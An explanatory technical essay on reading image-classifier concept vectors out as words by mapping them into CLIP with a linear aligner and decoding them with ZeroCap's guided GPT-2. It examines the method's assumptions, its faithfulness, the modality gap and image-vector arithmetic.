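# Reading a concept vector out as words without further training

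## The conjecture and what it assumes

A neural network computes with vectors, which are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. An image classifier turns a photograph into a vector before assigning a label, and a language model turns each piece of text into one before predicting the next piece. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, try to work out what these vectors represent. One method is to feed a vector into a system that already produces text and read the words that come out. The method is called an untrained readout if the system has not been trained for this task.

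The usual tools for interpreting a vector from inside a network require a guess first. A researcher proposes a concept, such as "stripes", builds a vector for it, and measures how well the two vectors agree. This procedure can't find a concept that nobody thinks to propose. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, pointed out that their own method for turning words into vectors had this limitation. So they proposed going the other way, from the vector to the word, and conjectured that existing models could do this with little or no modification.

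### Vectors, activations and concepts

A vector is a list of numbers. It can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in a space with one axis per number, so it has a direction and a length. The dot product compares two vectors by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 12 + 12 = 24. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths. Both lengths are 5 here, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Making the second vector ten times as long raises the dot product to 240 but leaves the cosine at 0.96. Two vectors can therefore have the same direction but very different lengths, and a text generator may be sensitive to both direction and length.

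An activation is the vector that a network computes at one layer for one input. In a language model, each activation corresponds to one token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers hope that a concept vector represents an idea rather than any one input.

Some concept vectors are already part of a trained network. The last layer of an image classifier, for example, has one row of weights for each class, called the class vector. To label a photograph, the network takes the dot product of the photograph's activation with each class vector, adds a constant for each class, and picks the class with the highest score. The class vector for "lion" is in the same space as the activations of lion photographs, but it is not the activation of any photograph.

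Other concept vectors come from examples. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) defines a "concept activation vector" this way. A researcher gathers photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, records the activations of both at one layer, and fits a flat boundary between the two groups. The concept vector is the arrow at right angles to that boundary. *ConEx* (2026), a method for explaining image classifiers, uses a simpler recipe that needs no boundary:

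$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

Here $\mu^{+}$ is the average activation over examples that contain the concept and $\mu^{-}$ the average over examples that do not.

Both recipes start from a concept the researcher can already name. Vectors with known names, such as class vectors, are mainly useful for testing whether the decoding works. A readout is more useful for unnamed directions that algorithms discover, such as sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that splits activations into sums of a few directions from a very large set, and nobody chooses in advance what each direction will mean. Moayeri and colleagues cited the difficulty of labelling discovered concepts as their reason for decoding vectors into text.

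### How a language model gets from a vector to a word

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In the account that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give of them, the model first looks up a starting vector for each token, the token's embedding. A stack of layers then adds to that vector. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

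$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{the output of layer } \ell$$

The running vector $h$, called the residual stream, has hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and then a small network called an MLP processes the result.

After the last layer the model has to choose a token. It holds an "unembedding" matrix with one row $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the dot product $u_t \cdot h$ is the score of token $t$, and the model turns the scores into probabilities:

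$$p(t) = \frac{e^{u_t \cdot h}}{\sum_{s} e^{u_s \cdot h}}$$

The language model picks the most likely next token, or draws one at random according to its predicted probabilities, then adds it to the text and runs again for the next one.

Every language model ends by translating a vector into a word, so decoding arbitrary vectors is less strange than it may sound. But the translation is this simple only at the very end. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, stresses that a vector from the middle of the network still has to pass through many non-linear steps. Layers add to a common stream, but that does not guarantee that a middle vector has any readable relation to the output vocabulary. Methods that read such vectors may work, but the note's argument implies that this has to be shown by experiment and can't be inferred from the architecture.

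### The conjecture

Moayeri and colleagues worked with image models, and their proposal relied on two existing systems. The first, OpenAI's CLIP, is a pair of encoders, one for images and one for text, trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the web so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. The second is a captioner, *ZeroCap* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2021), which uses CLIP to get GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, to describe photographs. GPT-2 doesn't receive the image, so CLIP scores how well each candidate continuation matches the image's vector, and ZeroCap uses the scores to steer GPT-2 towards better matches.

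ZeroCap was designed to caption natural images from their CLIP embeddings. Moayeri and colleagues conjectured that "passing a vector encoding some semantic notion can similarly be decoded", meaning that ZeroCap would caption the vector as if it were an image embedding, and the caption would name the notion. They tried this on the class vectors of three image classifiers, and human judges found the resulting word relevant in over 92% of cases.

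They argued that this should work because vision models and language models learn much of the same information and are therefore easy to connect. They cited earlier work that joined vision models to text generators for captioning and question answering. This is a reasonable argument that an image's vector can drive a language model, but it gives much weaker support to the conjecture's added claim that a vector no image produces can do so too.

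Tewel and colleagues had already provided some evidence on that step by subtracting one image's CLIP vector from another's and decoding the difference. A red apple minus a green one gave "Red", and many basketballs minus one basketball gave "a bunch". Moayeri and colleagues describe the decoding of general vectors as new relative to ZeroCap, which slightly overstates the novelty, since the differences ZeroCap decoded are not embeddings of any image either. Their newer contribution was to decode a vector that came from a network other than CLIP.

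The conjecture is also unclear about whether "can be decoded" means that some concept vectors yield fitting words or that any vector encoding a notion will. Someone with an unlabelled vector needs something close to the stronger version. They have no known name to check the answer against, so knowing that the method works for other vectors doesn't help much.

### Five assumptions

For a decoded word to tell the researcher what the vector stands for, five things have to hold.

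1. The vector encodes the notion. The example-based recipes return a vector for any two piles of examples, whatever the network makes of the difference between them. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes concept vectors that are inconsistent from one layer to the next, that are entangled with other concepts, or that depend on where in the image the concept appears. If most of the photographs in a "striped" pile show zebras, the vector may stand for zebras or for grassland, and even a perfect decoder will then not answer "stripes".

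2. The decoder's space matches the vector's space. Networks do not share coordinates. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate a transformer's whole residual stream, together with the matrices that interact with it, and the model would behave exactly as before, so the fortieth number in one model's vectors has no fixed relation to the fortieth in another's. Researchers can fit a map between two models, but when Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, carried activations from a Llama model to a Ministral model through such a map, the Ministral model almost never named the country a food comes from, against 11% when Llama read its own activations.

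3. The decoder copes with vectors that no natural input produces. A concept vector may have an unusual length, or combine components that never occur together in an activation. Nobody designed the decoder for such inputs, and its behaviour on them is anyone's guess until someone tries. Tewel and colleagues got "The event" for the direction from a skateboard to a skateboard tournament, but for the reverse direction, which has the same length, they got "schematic fossil view".

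4. Words exist for the notion. Training rewards a network for predicting well, and it may do so with distinctions that no language marks. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, note that researchers have no labels showing which models or decisions map onto human-readable concepts at all. A milder failure occurs when the word exists but the decoder cannot easily reach it: ZeroCap described zebras as striped animals, because GPT-2 splits "zebra" into "zeb" and "ra" and the search did not pick "zeb".

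5. The text comes from the vector and not from the decoder's prior, meaning what the decoder would tend to produce if the vector told it nothing. After the words "Image of a", GPT-2 already favours some continuations over others, and ZeroCap deliberately includes a term that holds the output close to GPT-2's own preferences so that the text stays fluent. In the class-vector experiment the word "replica" came out both for the Maltese, a breed of dog, and for the chiffonier, a piece of furniture, which looks more like a habit of GPT-2 than a fact about either vector.

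It is hard to tell from a readout when one of these assumptions has failed, because the decoder produces a word for any vector it receives, and the word is usually a real one. Even when the output is odd, it is hard to tell which assumption failed. "Schematic fossil view", for example, might come from an input too far from CLIP's usual range, or from a difference between two scenes that has no short name in English.

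If the last assumption fails, the results can still look like success. A decoder that tends to produce "dog" after "Image of a" will be right about many class vectors in a set with many dog breeds, even though the vectors contributed nothing. The natural control is to feed the decoder random vectors, or another class's vector, and count how often the same words come out. Without such a comparison, a high rate of fitting words is weaker evidence than it appears.

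### What "no training" can mean

Authors use "no training" or "zero-shot" for arrangements that differ quite a lot.

In the strictest version, the researcher changes no weights and fits no additional parameters. This is possible when the target model, whose vector the researcher wants to read, and the reader model, which writes the text, are copies of the same network, because the vector is then already in the reader's coordinates. Li and colleagues describe one family of language-model methods that works this way, in which the researcher inserts the activation into a second run of the same model without extra training. If the two models differ, the researcher has to fit a map between their coordinates.

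A looser arrangement allows fitting a small map once, as Moayeri and colleagues did. They write that decoding works "with no additional training", but they had already trained an aligner, a linear map from the classifier's vectors to CLIP's. They fitted this map on images without captions or labels, and it works for every vector from that classifier. Fitting it is still training, and the choice of what to fit affects what information the map preserves. They warned that a mapping function might significantly change the meaning of its input, so they used only linear maps with a constant offset. When they fitted the map to predict labels in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, instead of to reproduce CLIP's vectors, accuracy on tasks unrelated to ImageNet fell by roughly 11%. Their explanation was that such a map can discard information that isn't needed to predict the chosen labels.

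ZeroCap uses optimisation during the readout. Tewel and colleagues state that no training takes place, and GPT-2's and CLIP's weights do stay fixed. But for each new token, the method takes five steps of gradient descent, the procedure that normally trains networks, on GPT-2's stored record of the text so far. It learns nothing that carries over to the next image. Still, the output comes from a search for text that scores well with CLIP, rather than a single pass through a fixed decoder, and a search can find text that scores well for poor reasons.

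Moayeri and colleagues' experiment combines a fitted map with optimisation at reading time, but it does not train the decoder on pairs of vectors and descriptions. From here on, "untrained readout" means any method that omits this training. Such a method can still rely on human descriptions. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captions, and Tewel and colleagues concede that this is arguably the same type of supervision that ordinary captioning systems get.

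### Plausible, relevant, faithful

Suppose the decoder has returned a word. Whether it is the right word depends on the standard, and the literature uses at least three.

A description is plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) cites a related warning that a faithful explanation is not the same as a correct justification of the answer, because correct grounds for an answer exist whether or not the model used them. By analogy, a description of a single vector is faithful if it is true of what the vector encodes in the target model. Relevance lies between plausibility and faithfulness. Moayeri and colleagues tested for relevance by showing judges a collage of images from a class and asking whether the decoded word had anything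 to do with them.

One of their cases shows how the standards can differ. For the class "water tower", one classifier's vector decoded to "tower" and another's to "freeway". "Tower" is plausible and relevant. "Freeway" is a poor name for the class, but Moayeri and colleagues give it as an example of a spurious feature, something that often appears in the images without being the object itself. If the second classifier raises its "water tower" score when it detects a road, "freeway" is a faithful and valuable description. Otherwise, the word is relevant to the photographs but false about the network. The judges could not settle this because they looked only at the photographs. Settling it would take an intervention, such as removing the roads from the images and checking whether the score drops.

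Jacovi and Goldberg would go further and keep human judgement out of the evaluation of faithfulness, because people who could judge whether an explanation fits the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Applied strictly, this argument rules out the 92% figure as evidence of faithfulness, which seems a bit too strict for class vectors. The vector for "lion" raises the score for "lion" by construction, so a judge who knows the class name knows something true about the vector, even without knowing which visual cues the network relies on. For a direction that an algorithm discovered, the judge has no such knowledge, and the objection applies in full.

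Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any short explanation of a large network loses information, so somebody can always find a case where it is wrong. They propose asking how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. A single word for a vector of 2,048 numbers will leave things out. "Lizard" for the class "American alligator" is too broad and biologically wrong, but it may capture a good part of what the class vector responds to.

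## From a vision model's vector to a word: the linear map and the guided generator

Moayeri and colleagues put a class vector into words in three stages. They rescale the vector, map it into CLIP's space with a linear aligner, and pass the result to ZeroCap, which steers GPT-2 towards a word that CLIP scores as a good match. The output therefore depends on which parts of the vector the aligner carries into CLIP's space and on how ZeroCap turns them into English.

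### Fitting the map

The aligner turns an activation $z$ from the classifier into a vector in CLIP's space:

$$h(z) = W^{\top} z + b$$

Here $W$ is a matrix and $b$ is a fixed vector, the constant offset. To find them, Moayeri and colleagues run ImageNet's training images through both the classifier's encoder $f_s$ and the image encoder $f_t$ of CLIP ViT-B/16, one of several published versions of CLIP. They then choose the $W$ and $b$ that bring the mapped vectors as close as possible to CLIP's own:

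$$\min_{W,b}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\lVert W^{\top} f_s(x_i) + b - f_t(x_i) \right\rVert^2$$

This is least-squares regression, with one regression for each number in CLIP's vector. They solve it by gradient descent, in about six passes over the images. They first rescale the activations to a variance of 4.5, because some models' activations are so small that limited numerical precision spoils the fit.

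The offset has a simple meaning. An exact least-squares fit sends the average input to the average output. If $\mu_s$ is the classifier's average activation and $\mu_t$ is CLIP's average image vector, then $b = \mu_t - W^{\top}\mu_s$, and the map becomes

$$h(z) = \mu_t + W^{\top}(z - \mu_s)$$

So the aligner starts from CLIP's average image embedding and adjusts it based on how the activation differs from the classifier's average activation. This makes sense for activations produced by photographs, but is less obviously right for a vector that no photograph produced.

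The linear map also loses information. ResNet-50, one of the three classifiers, produces 2,048 numbers per image, while the shared space of CLIP ViT-B/16 has 512 dimensions. Any linear map from 2,048 dimensions to 512 sends at least 1,536 independent directions to zero, so any part of a concept vector along those directions is lost before GPT-2 starts generating text. The regression keeps the directions that help predict CLIP's vectors for ImageNet photographs, so a distinction that the classifier uses but that has no counterpart in CLIP's vectors is likely to be lost.

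*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) makes a related criticism, that methods aligning whole-image features with language describe what is visible in the image rather than what drives the prediction. It instead identifies the neurons that contribute to the prediction and emphasises their features before mapping them into CLIP's space. The criticism applies less to class vectors than to whole-image features, because a class vector consists of the weights that drive the prediction. But Moayeri and colleagues still fit $W$ on whole-image features, so the map itself is biased towards features that CLIP captures.

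### How much the map preserves

One of Moayeri and colleagues' two main measures is R², the share of the variation in CLIP's vectors that the mapped vectors account for. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the map does no better than predicting the average vector every time. They tried many pairs of models, including some that didn't map to CLIP, and R² was above 0.6 in many cases. It was higher between models with the same architecture or training procedure.

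An R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation unexplained. This doesn't affect the readout if the missing part is noise or fine visual detail, but the readout fails if it includes the concept in question. Because R² is averaged over all images, it can't distinguish these cases.

Their other measure asks whether the mapped vectors are still useful. They take the source model's activations, map them into the target model's space, and apply the target model's own classification layer. The resulting accuracy is the "aligned accuracy", and dividing it by the target model's normal accuracy gives the "retained accuracy":

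$$\text{retained accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy of } g_t(h(f_s(x)))}{\text{accuracy of } g_t(f_t(x))}$$

where $g_t$ is the target's classification layer. If a target model normally gets 76% of test images right and gets 72% right on mapped activations, the retained accuracy is 72/76, or about 95%. Many models aligned well to CLIP by this measure, which surprised Moayeri and colleagues, since CLIP had different training data and learned from captions. The reverse direction, from CLIP to other models, worked less well. They attribute this mainly to the smaller number of dimensions in CLIP's space, which gives the regression less to work with.

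Retained accuracy shows whether the classes stay separable after the map and land roughly where the target's classification layer can recognize them, not how closely the mapped vectors copy the target's. Supervised vision transformers scored above 100% when their mapped vectors were classified with other models' classification layers. A perfect copy of the target's vectors would give exactly 100%, so the excess must come from extra information in the source model. These results concern activations of ordinary photographs, but the readout needs the map to work on class vectors.

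Fitting the linear map doesn't take much data. A random fifth of ImageNet's training images was roughly enough to reach the target model's accuracy. The images from about a third of the classes were also roughly enough, which suggests that the map carries over to categories absent from the fitting data. Both tests used SimCLR, an image model trained without labels, as the target. The results probably extend to CLIP, but these tests don't establish that.

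Comparing mapped activations with CLIP's text vectors gives more direct evidence about concepts. CLIP classifies an image by encoding phrases such as "a photo of a reptile" and choosing the phrase whose vector has the highest cosine with the image's. Moayeri and colleagues did the same with mapped activations from models that had never been trained on text. Self-supervised vision transformers, which learn from images without class labels, reached 85% accuracy on a problem with 17 categories. In a separate test on photographs with 28 annotated attributes, ranking images by the cosine between their mapped activations and an attribute's text vector gave an AUROC of 0.8. AUROC is the probability that a random image with the attribute scores above a random image without it, so guessing would give 0.5.

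In the attribute test, models did best on parts of objects, with nearly perfect scores for some, and worst on colours. Moayeri and colleagues also report that most models beat CLIP itself at recognising colours, which seems to conflict with this result. But that colour test has only eleven images, one plain patch for each colour, so the attribute test is probably the better guide.

The clearest weakness was on handwritten digits and photographs of house numbers, where most models did only marginally better than chance. One ResNet, trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input, did about twice as well as the others on handwritten digits, but still far worse than CLIP, which also did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned what distinguishes one digit from another, because digits are of little use for recognising ImageNet objects.

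This is plausible, but the same result would follow if the models did encode digits and the aligner dropped them. The aligner was trained only on ImageNet photographs, where digits explain very little of the variation in CLIP's vectors. One could separate the two explanations by training a simple digit classifier on the original activations and another on the mapped ones. If the first worked and the second failed, the map would be losing the digit information. The difference matters when decoding an unknown vector, because a missing concept could mean that the network lacks it or that the readout misses it.

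The map can also be fitted to predict ImageNet labels, by choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the mapped activation of each labelled image has a high cosine with the text vector of its class name. This version did about 5% better on tasks resembling ImageNet but roughly 11% worse on unrelated tasks such as recognising textures, shapes and hair colour. The trade-off was better for vision transformers, which gained 8.5% on the related tasks and lost 7.7% on the unrelated ones, than for ResNets, which gained 1.5% and lost 14.7%. This version might be a reasonable choice for naming ImageNet classes with a transformer, but the regression, which the pipeline uses, is better for finding concepts that nobody listed.

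### Points and directions

The aligner learns from activations, which are points in the classifier's space. A concept vector is often a direction, such as the difference between two average activations. The aligner adds the offset $b$ to each point it maps, but the offset cancels when one mapped point is subtracted from another.

Suppose that the classifier's space and CLIP's space both have two dimensions, that $W$ is the identity matrix (so it changes nothing), and that $b = (0, 1)$. Take a concept direction $d = (0.1, 0)$. The full aligner gives

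$$h(d) = (0.1, 0) + (0, 1) = (0.1, 1)$$

This result has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1.01} \approx 0.995$ with $b$ but only about 0.1 with the original direction. A decoder that compares vectors by cosine will therefore describe something very close to $b$, and its output would be much the same for any other short direction.

For a difference between two activations, the right treatment follows from the algebra:

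$$h(z_1) - h(z_2) = W^{\top}(z_1 - z_2)$$

The offset cancels, so a difference should go through $W^{\top}$ alone. In the example, this gives $(0.1, 0)$, which points exactly along the concept.

Class vectors are an awkward case because the classifier uses them only to compute scores. Adding the same vector $u$ to every class vector would add $u \cdot z$ to every class's score and change no prediction. The class vectors' position relative to the origin is therefore partly arbitrary, which makes them more like directions than points.

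Moayeri and colleagues write in their appendix that they rescale each class vector, align it to CLIP "using a linear aligner", and decode it. They define the aligner with the offset $b$, so they presumably added $b$ to the class vectors, but they don't say so when describing this step.

Class vectors can be much shorter or longer than activations, so Moayeri and colleagues multiply all of a model's class vectors by one constant to give their elements the same variance as the activations used in fitting. They report that this "drastically improved performance", especially for the transformers, which suggests that $b$ was present. Rescaling should have made no difference without $b$, because multiplying a vector by ten before applying $W^{\top}$ makes the result ten times as long but leaves its direction unchanged, and ZeroCap compares directions. When $b$ is added, the scale matters a great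 deal. If $d$ in the example grows from $(0.1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, the cosine between the output and $b$ drops from 0.995 to 0.71. Rescaling could also have made a difference without $b$ if their implementation skipped the step that normalises lengths. The written description doesn't make clear whether $b$ was included, and if it was, rescaling would reduce its influence without removing it.

There is another problem with sending a class vector through a map built for activations. The classifier scores an activation $z$ by taking $w \cdot z$, where $w$ is the class vector. A vector $v$ in CLIP's space gives the mapped activations the same scores, up to a constant, if

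$$v \cdot (W^{\top} z) = (Wv) \cdot z = w \cdot z$$

for every $z$, which requires $Wv = w$. The pipeline computes $W^{\top} w$ instead. The two agree if $W$ only rotates the space, but not if it stretches some axes more than others. Let $W$ leave the first axis alone and shrink the second to a tenth, and let $w = (1, 1)$. The pipeline's answer is $(1, 0.1)$, while the vector that preserves the scores is $(1, 10)$. Their cosine is 0.2.

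Both answers can be defended. $W^{\top} w$ treats the class vector as a sort of typical example and gives the corresponding vector in CLIP's space. The other treats it as a detector and gives a CLIP direction meant to detect the same thing. Treating it as a detector seems better suited to finding out what the classifier responds to. Moayeri and colleagues mention a similar approach, which would use no images and would fit the aligner so that the classifier's last layer equals the aligner followed by a fixed classification layer in CLIP's space. They thought it might preserve the original model's behaviour more faithfully, and left it for future work.

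### How ZeroCap writes

ZeroCap needs a vector in CLIP's space, a language model and a few opening words. In their *Supplementary Material*, Tewel, Shalev and colleagues specify the medium-sized GPT-2, with 345 million parameters, and a CLIP equivalent to ViT-B/32. Moayeri and colleagues instead align to ViT-B/16. The two versions of CLIP were trained separately and do not share coordinates, so the pipeline has to use ViT-B/16's own text encoder. Moayeri and colleagues don't mention switching encoders, but the pipeline could hardly have produced so many fitting words otherwise.

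ZeroCap adjusts GPT-2's context cache, which stores two sets of vectors, called keys and values, for every token at each layer. GPT-2 uses them to look up information about earlier tokens when it processes later ones. For each new token, ZeroCap takes the following steps.

1. GPT-2 reads the text so far, initially "Image of a", and assigns a probability to every possible next token.
2. ZeroCap takes the 512 most probable tokens and appends each one to the text, which gives 512 candidate phrases.
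3. CLIP's text encoder turns each phrase into a vector, and ZeroCap computes its cosine with the vector being decoded.
4. ZeroCap converts the cosines into a target distribution over the candidates.
5. Five steps of gradient descent adjust the cache so that GPT-2's predictions move towards this target without straying far from the original predictions.
6. GPT-2 predicts the next token from the adjusted cache, and the procedure starts again.

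The target probability of candidate $k$, whose phrase is $s_k$, is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\left(\cos(E(s_k), v)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(E(s_j), v)/\tau\right)}$$

where $E$ is CLIP's text encoder, $v$ is the vector being decoded, and the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01. Such a low temperature makes small differences decisive. Tewel and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a bald eagle, where GPT-2 on its own would continue "Image of a bald" with "man". If the phrase with "eagle" had a cosine of 0.30 with the image and the phrase with "man" had 0.25, the target would favour "eagle" by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 148.

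The gradient steps then reduce a loss with two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda L_{\text{CE}}, \qquad L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\sum_k p_k \log q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to candidate $k$ with the adjusted cache. The first term is small when GPT-2's predictions agree with CLIP's scores. The second term, weighted by $\lambda = 0.2$, measures how far the predictions have moved from GPT-2's original ones. ZeroCap normalises the gradient separately in each layer and takes steps of size 0.3.

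For full captions, the method also keeps five partial captions at once, halves the probability of any token used in the last four steps, and gradually makes ending the sentence more likely. It then returns the caption with the lowest CLIP loss. The search takes about three seconds on a single graphics card of the time. For class vectors, Moayeri and colleagues limited the output to one word to reduce GPT-2's hallucinations and kept the other settings at their captioning defaults.

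When the output is a single word, the method is close to ranking a list. GPT-2 supplies 512 candidates to follow "Image of a", CLIP ranks them against the vector, and the gradient steps blend this ranking with GPT-2's own probabilities. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so CLIP never scores roughly 99% of them, and ZeroCap sets their target probability to zero. If the right word isn't among the 512, it can't be recovered, however well it matches the vector. GPT-2 therefore restricts the possible words before the vector has any influence, and the candidate list is the same for every class vector because every run starts from the same three words.

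### Why ZeroCap doesn't simply follow CLIP

Tewel and colleagues tried dropping GPT-2's preferences and choosing whichever words CLIP scores highest. They measured the match to the image with CLIPScore, which is based on CLIP's own cosine similarity, and fluency with perplexity, which is lower when another language model predicts the text better. They also asked 40 people to choose the best caption for each of 50 images.

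| Method | CLIPScore | Perplexity | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick each token for its CLIP score alone | 0.98 | 8.61 | 8.9% |
| Pick each token for a mix of CLIP and language-model scores | 0.91 | 6.04 | 20.6% |
| ZeroCap | 0.87 | 5.50 | 70.5% |

The captions with the highest CLIP score were the ones people liked least. For a baseball cap, picking tokens by CLIP score alone gave "A mock cap 2013 Montreal and Leaf Blue", while ZeroCap gave "A promotional cap from the Toronto Blue Jays 10/09 season". The first looks like a pile of fragments that each raise the score. The second reads like English but adds a season that the cap may not show. Guided generation generally has this problem, because reducing the language model's influence produces text that exploits the scorer, while increasing it produces fluent text with more of the language model's own guesses. Raising $\lambda$ increases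 that influence, which improves fluency but lowers the match with CLIP.

On COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, ZeroCap scored 0.87 on CLIPScore, against 0.77 or 0.78 for three systems trained on human captions. But CLIPScore is close to what ZeroCap optimises, so this is weak evidence of better captions. On BLEU-4, which counts four-word sequences shared with human captions, ZeroCap scored 2.6 and the strongest trained system scored 41.0. This comparison favours the trained systems, because they had learned the phrasing of COCO's annotators. In a fairer test, people rated how well captions matched 50 images from the web, on a scale from 1 to 5. ZeroCap scored 3.98, and ClipCap, a captioner that feeds CLIP vectors to a fine-tuned GPT-2, scored 3.21. So ZeroCap conveys a good deal about an ordinary image, but *CLIP-Free Label-Free Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports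 better zero-shot captions than earlier CLIP-based methods.

Some details in ZeroCap's captions clearly come from somewhere other than the image. It described a tray of airline food as a meal "being served on the Boeing 707 aircraft", though probably nothing on the tray identified the plane. Tewel and colleagues found that captions also included photographers' names and references to Flickr, the photo-sharing site, which they attribute to CLIP's web training data. They reduced this by penalising tokens that start with a capital letter, but the captions then reflected less knowledge of real people and places. Some additions were offensive. ZeroCap described an abstract illustration of a terrorist as Palestinian, and a child as an immigrant on the basis of racial characteristics. Anyone can check a caption against its picture, but in a readout of an unknown vector, the same additions would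 look like discoveries about the network.

### The gap between images and captions

The scoring step compares an image-like vector with text vectors. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that CLIP and similar models place images and texts in clearly separate regions of their shared space. They call this the modality gap. Even the closest caption to an image can be further from it than an unrelated image is.

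Liang and colleagues trace the gap to two causes. A freshly initialised deep network sends all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and two encoders with different random weights produce two different cones, so the gap exists before training starts. Training then fails to close it. CLIP learns from batches of image-caption pairs with a contrastive loss, which for matching images to captions is

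$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine between image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss falls when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. Adding the same amount to every $s_{ij}$ changes nothing, because the extra factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator. An overall distance between images and captions can therefore persist as long as the ranking comes out right.

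Later work disputes the causes of the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulated an idealised case without the factors that earlier papers had blamed, including the initial cones, and still found a gap after training. It concludes that the contrastive loss itself creates the gap and proposes calling it the "contrastive gap". *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and captions that carry less information than their images. The gap's existence is much less disputed, and *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes it as common in CLIP-like models.

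This probably has little effect on ZeroCap for a normal image. ZeroCap's target distribution has the same form as the contrastive loss, so a distance that is the same for all 512 candidates cancels out. But if some candidate phrases are nearer to the image region than others, they score higher for reasons unrelated to the vector's content, and the low temperature magnifies this advantage.

A small example shows when the bonus matters. In a space with three axes, images lie on the positive side of the first axis and captions on the negative side. The second axis stands for "lion" and the third for "photo". The caption "lion" is at $(-0.8, 0.6, 0)$, and the caption "photo" is at $(-0.6, 0, 0.8)$, slightly closer to the image region. All the vectors have length 1, to within rounding, so their dot products are cosines.

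| Vector being decoded | Cosine with "lion" | Cosine with "photo" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a lion, (0.8, 0.6, 0) | −0.28 | −0.48 | "lion" |
| Mostly average image, a little lion, (0.99, 0.14, 0) | −0.71 | −0.59 | "photo" |
| Pure lion direction, (0, 1, 0) | 0.60 | 0 | "lion" |

The second row shows what the aligner's offset $b$ can produce. If $b$ dominates the mapped class vector, the vector mostly encodes "image" in general, and the output word is the candidate closest to the image region. Many unrelated classes would then get the same generic word. The third row shows the benefit of dropping the offset, which also removes the component that contributes to the bonus.

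Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so a faint direction counts as much as a strong one. If two images differ only slightly in the relevant concept, the difference between their vectors may be mostly noise, and ZeroCap will still search for words that match it.

One way to correct the gap is to shift all image vectors by the same constant so that they land among the text vectors. Liang and colleagues tried such shifts and found that changing the size of the gap can improve CLIP's zero-shot classification. But *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* notes that narrowing the gap after training may also harm performance on later tasks, so it isn't safe to close it completely by default. Moayeri and colleagues describe no correction for the gap in their pipeline.

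### Arithmetic with images

ZeroCap's experiments include vectors that are not image embeddings, and they are the best available evidence on how it handles such vectors before an aligner is added. Tewel and colleagues add and subtract CLIP vectors and use the result as $v$ in the scoring formula. Subtracting a photograph of an aeroplane from a caricature of one gave "A caricature illustration". Adding a police officer's hat to a man running gave a caption that starts "A police officer", and adding an apple to a phone gave "Apple's iPhone released".

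They also combined subtraction and addition to solve analogies. Subtracting the American flag from a picture of Barack Obama leaves a direction that should stand for leadership. Adding the German flag to that direction gave "Angela Merkel". To test this systematically, they built a benchmark of 320 relations, such as food to country. In a typical item, they take the direction from sushi to Japan, add it to a picture of pizza, and check whether the output contains "Italy".

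| Relation | ZeroCap, answer in first five words | ClipCap, answer in first five words |
|---|---|---|
| Building to country | 32% | 3.5% |
| Country to capital | 32% | 0% |
| CEO to company | 30% | 5% |
| Food to country | 33% | 0% |
| Leader to country | 28% | 24% |

A success rate of about 30% is respectable for such an unusual task. ClipCap, which uses the same kinds of model but fine-tunes GPT-2 on captions, mostly fails at it. Tewel and colleagues' claim that ClipCap fails to retrieve the correct answer is too strong for the leader-to-country relation, where the two methods perform almost equally. Even ZeroCap scores much lower on the stricter measure of single-word precision, between 0.03 and 0.14.

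The benchmark is weaker evidence about directions than it appears, because it tests analogies of the form $C + B - A$. Any component that all images share is added twice and subtracted once, so the result still contains it and resembles an image vector. In a plain difference $B - A$, the shared component cancels. ZeroCap's evidence on plain differences is a figure with about ten hand-picked examples, including a "schematic fossil view" that Tewel and colleagues call irrelevant. A class vector sent through $W^{\top}$ alone would resemble these differences, while the full aligner also adds CLIP's average image, which brings the vector nearer to the analogies.

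On the benchmark, ZeroCap answered "Sydney" where the capital was Canberra. Tewel and colleagues attribute this to Sydney's greater popularity on the web, which they checked with Google Trends. For the pyramids it named Sinai, a region of Egypt, and for a Canadian leader it gave "Canadian" instead of "Canada", which the scoring counts as an error. Some outputs were not answers, such as "flag" or "flickr image".

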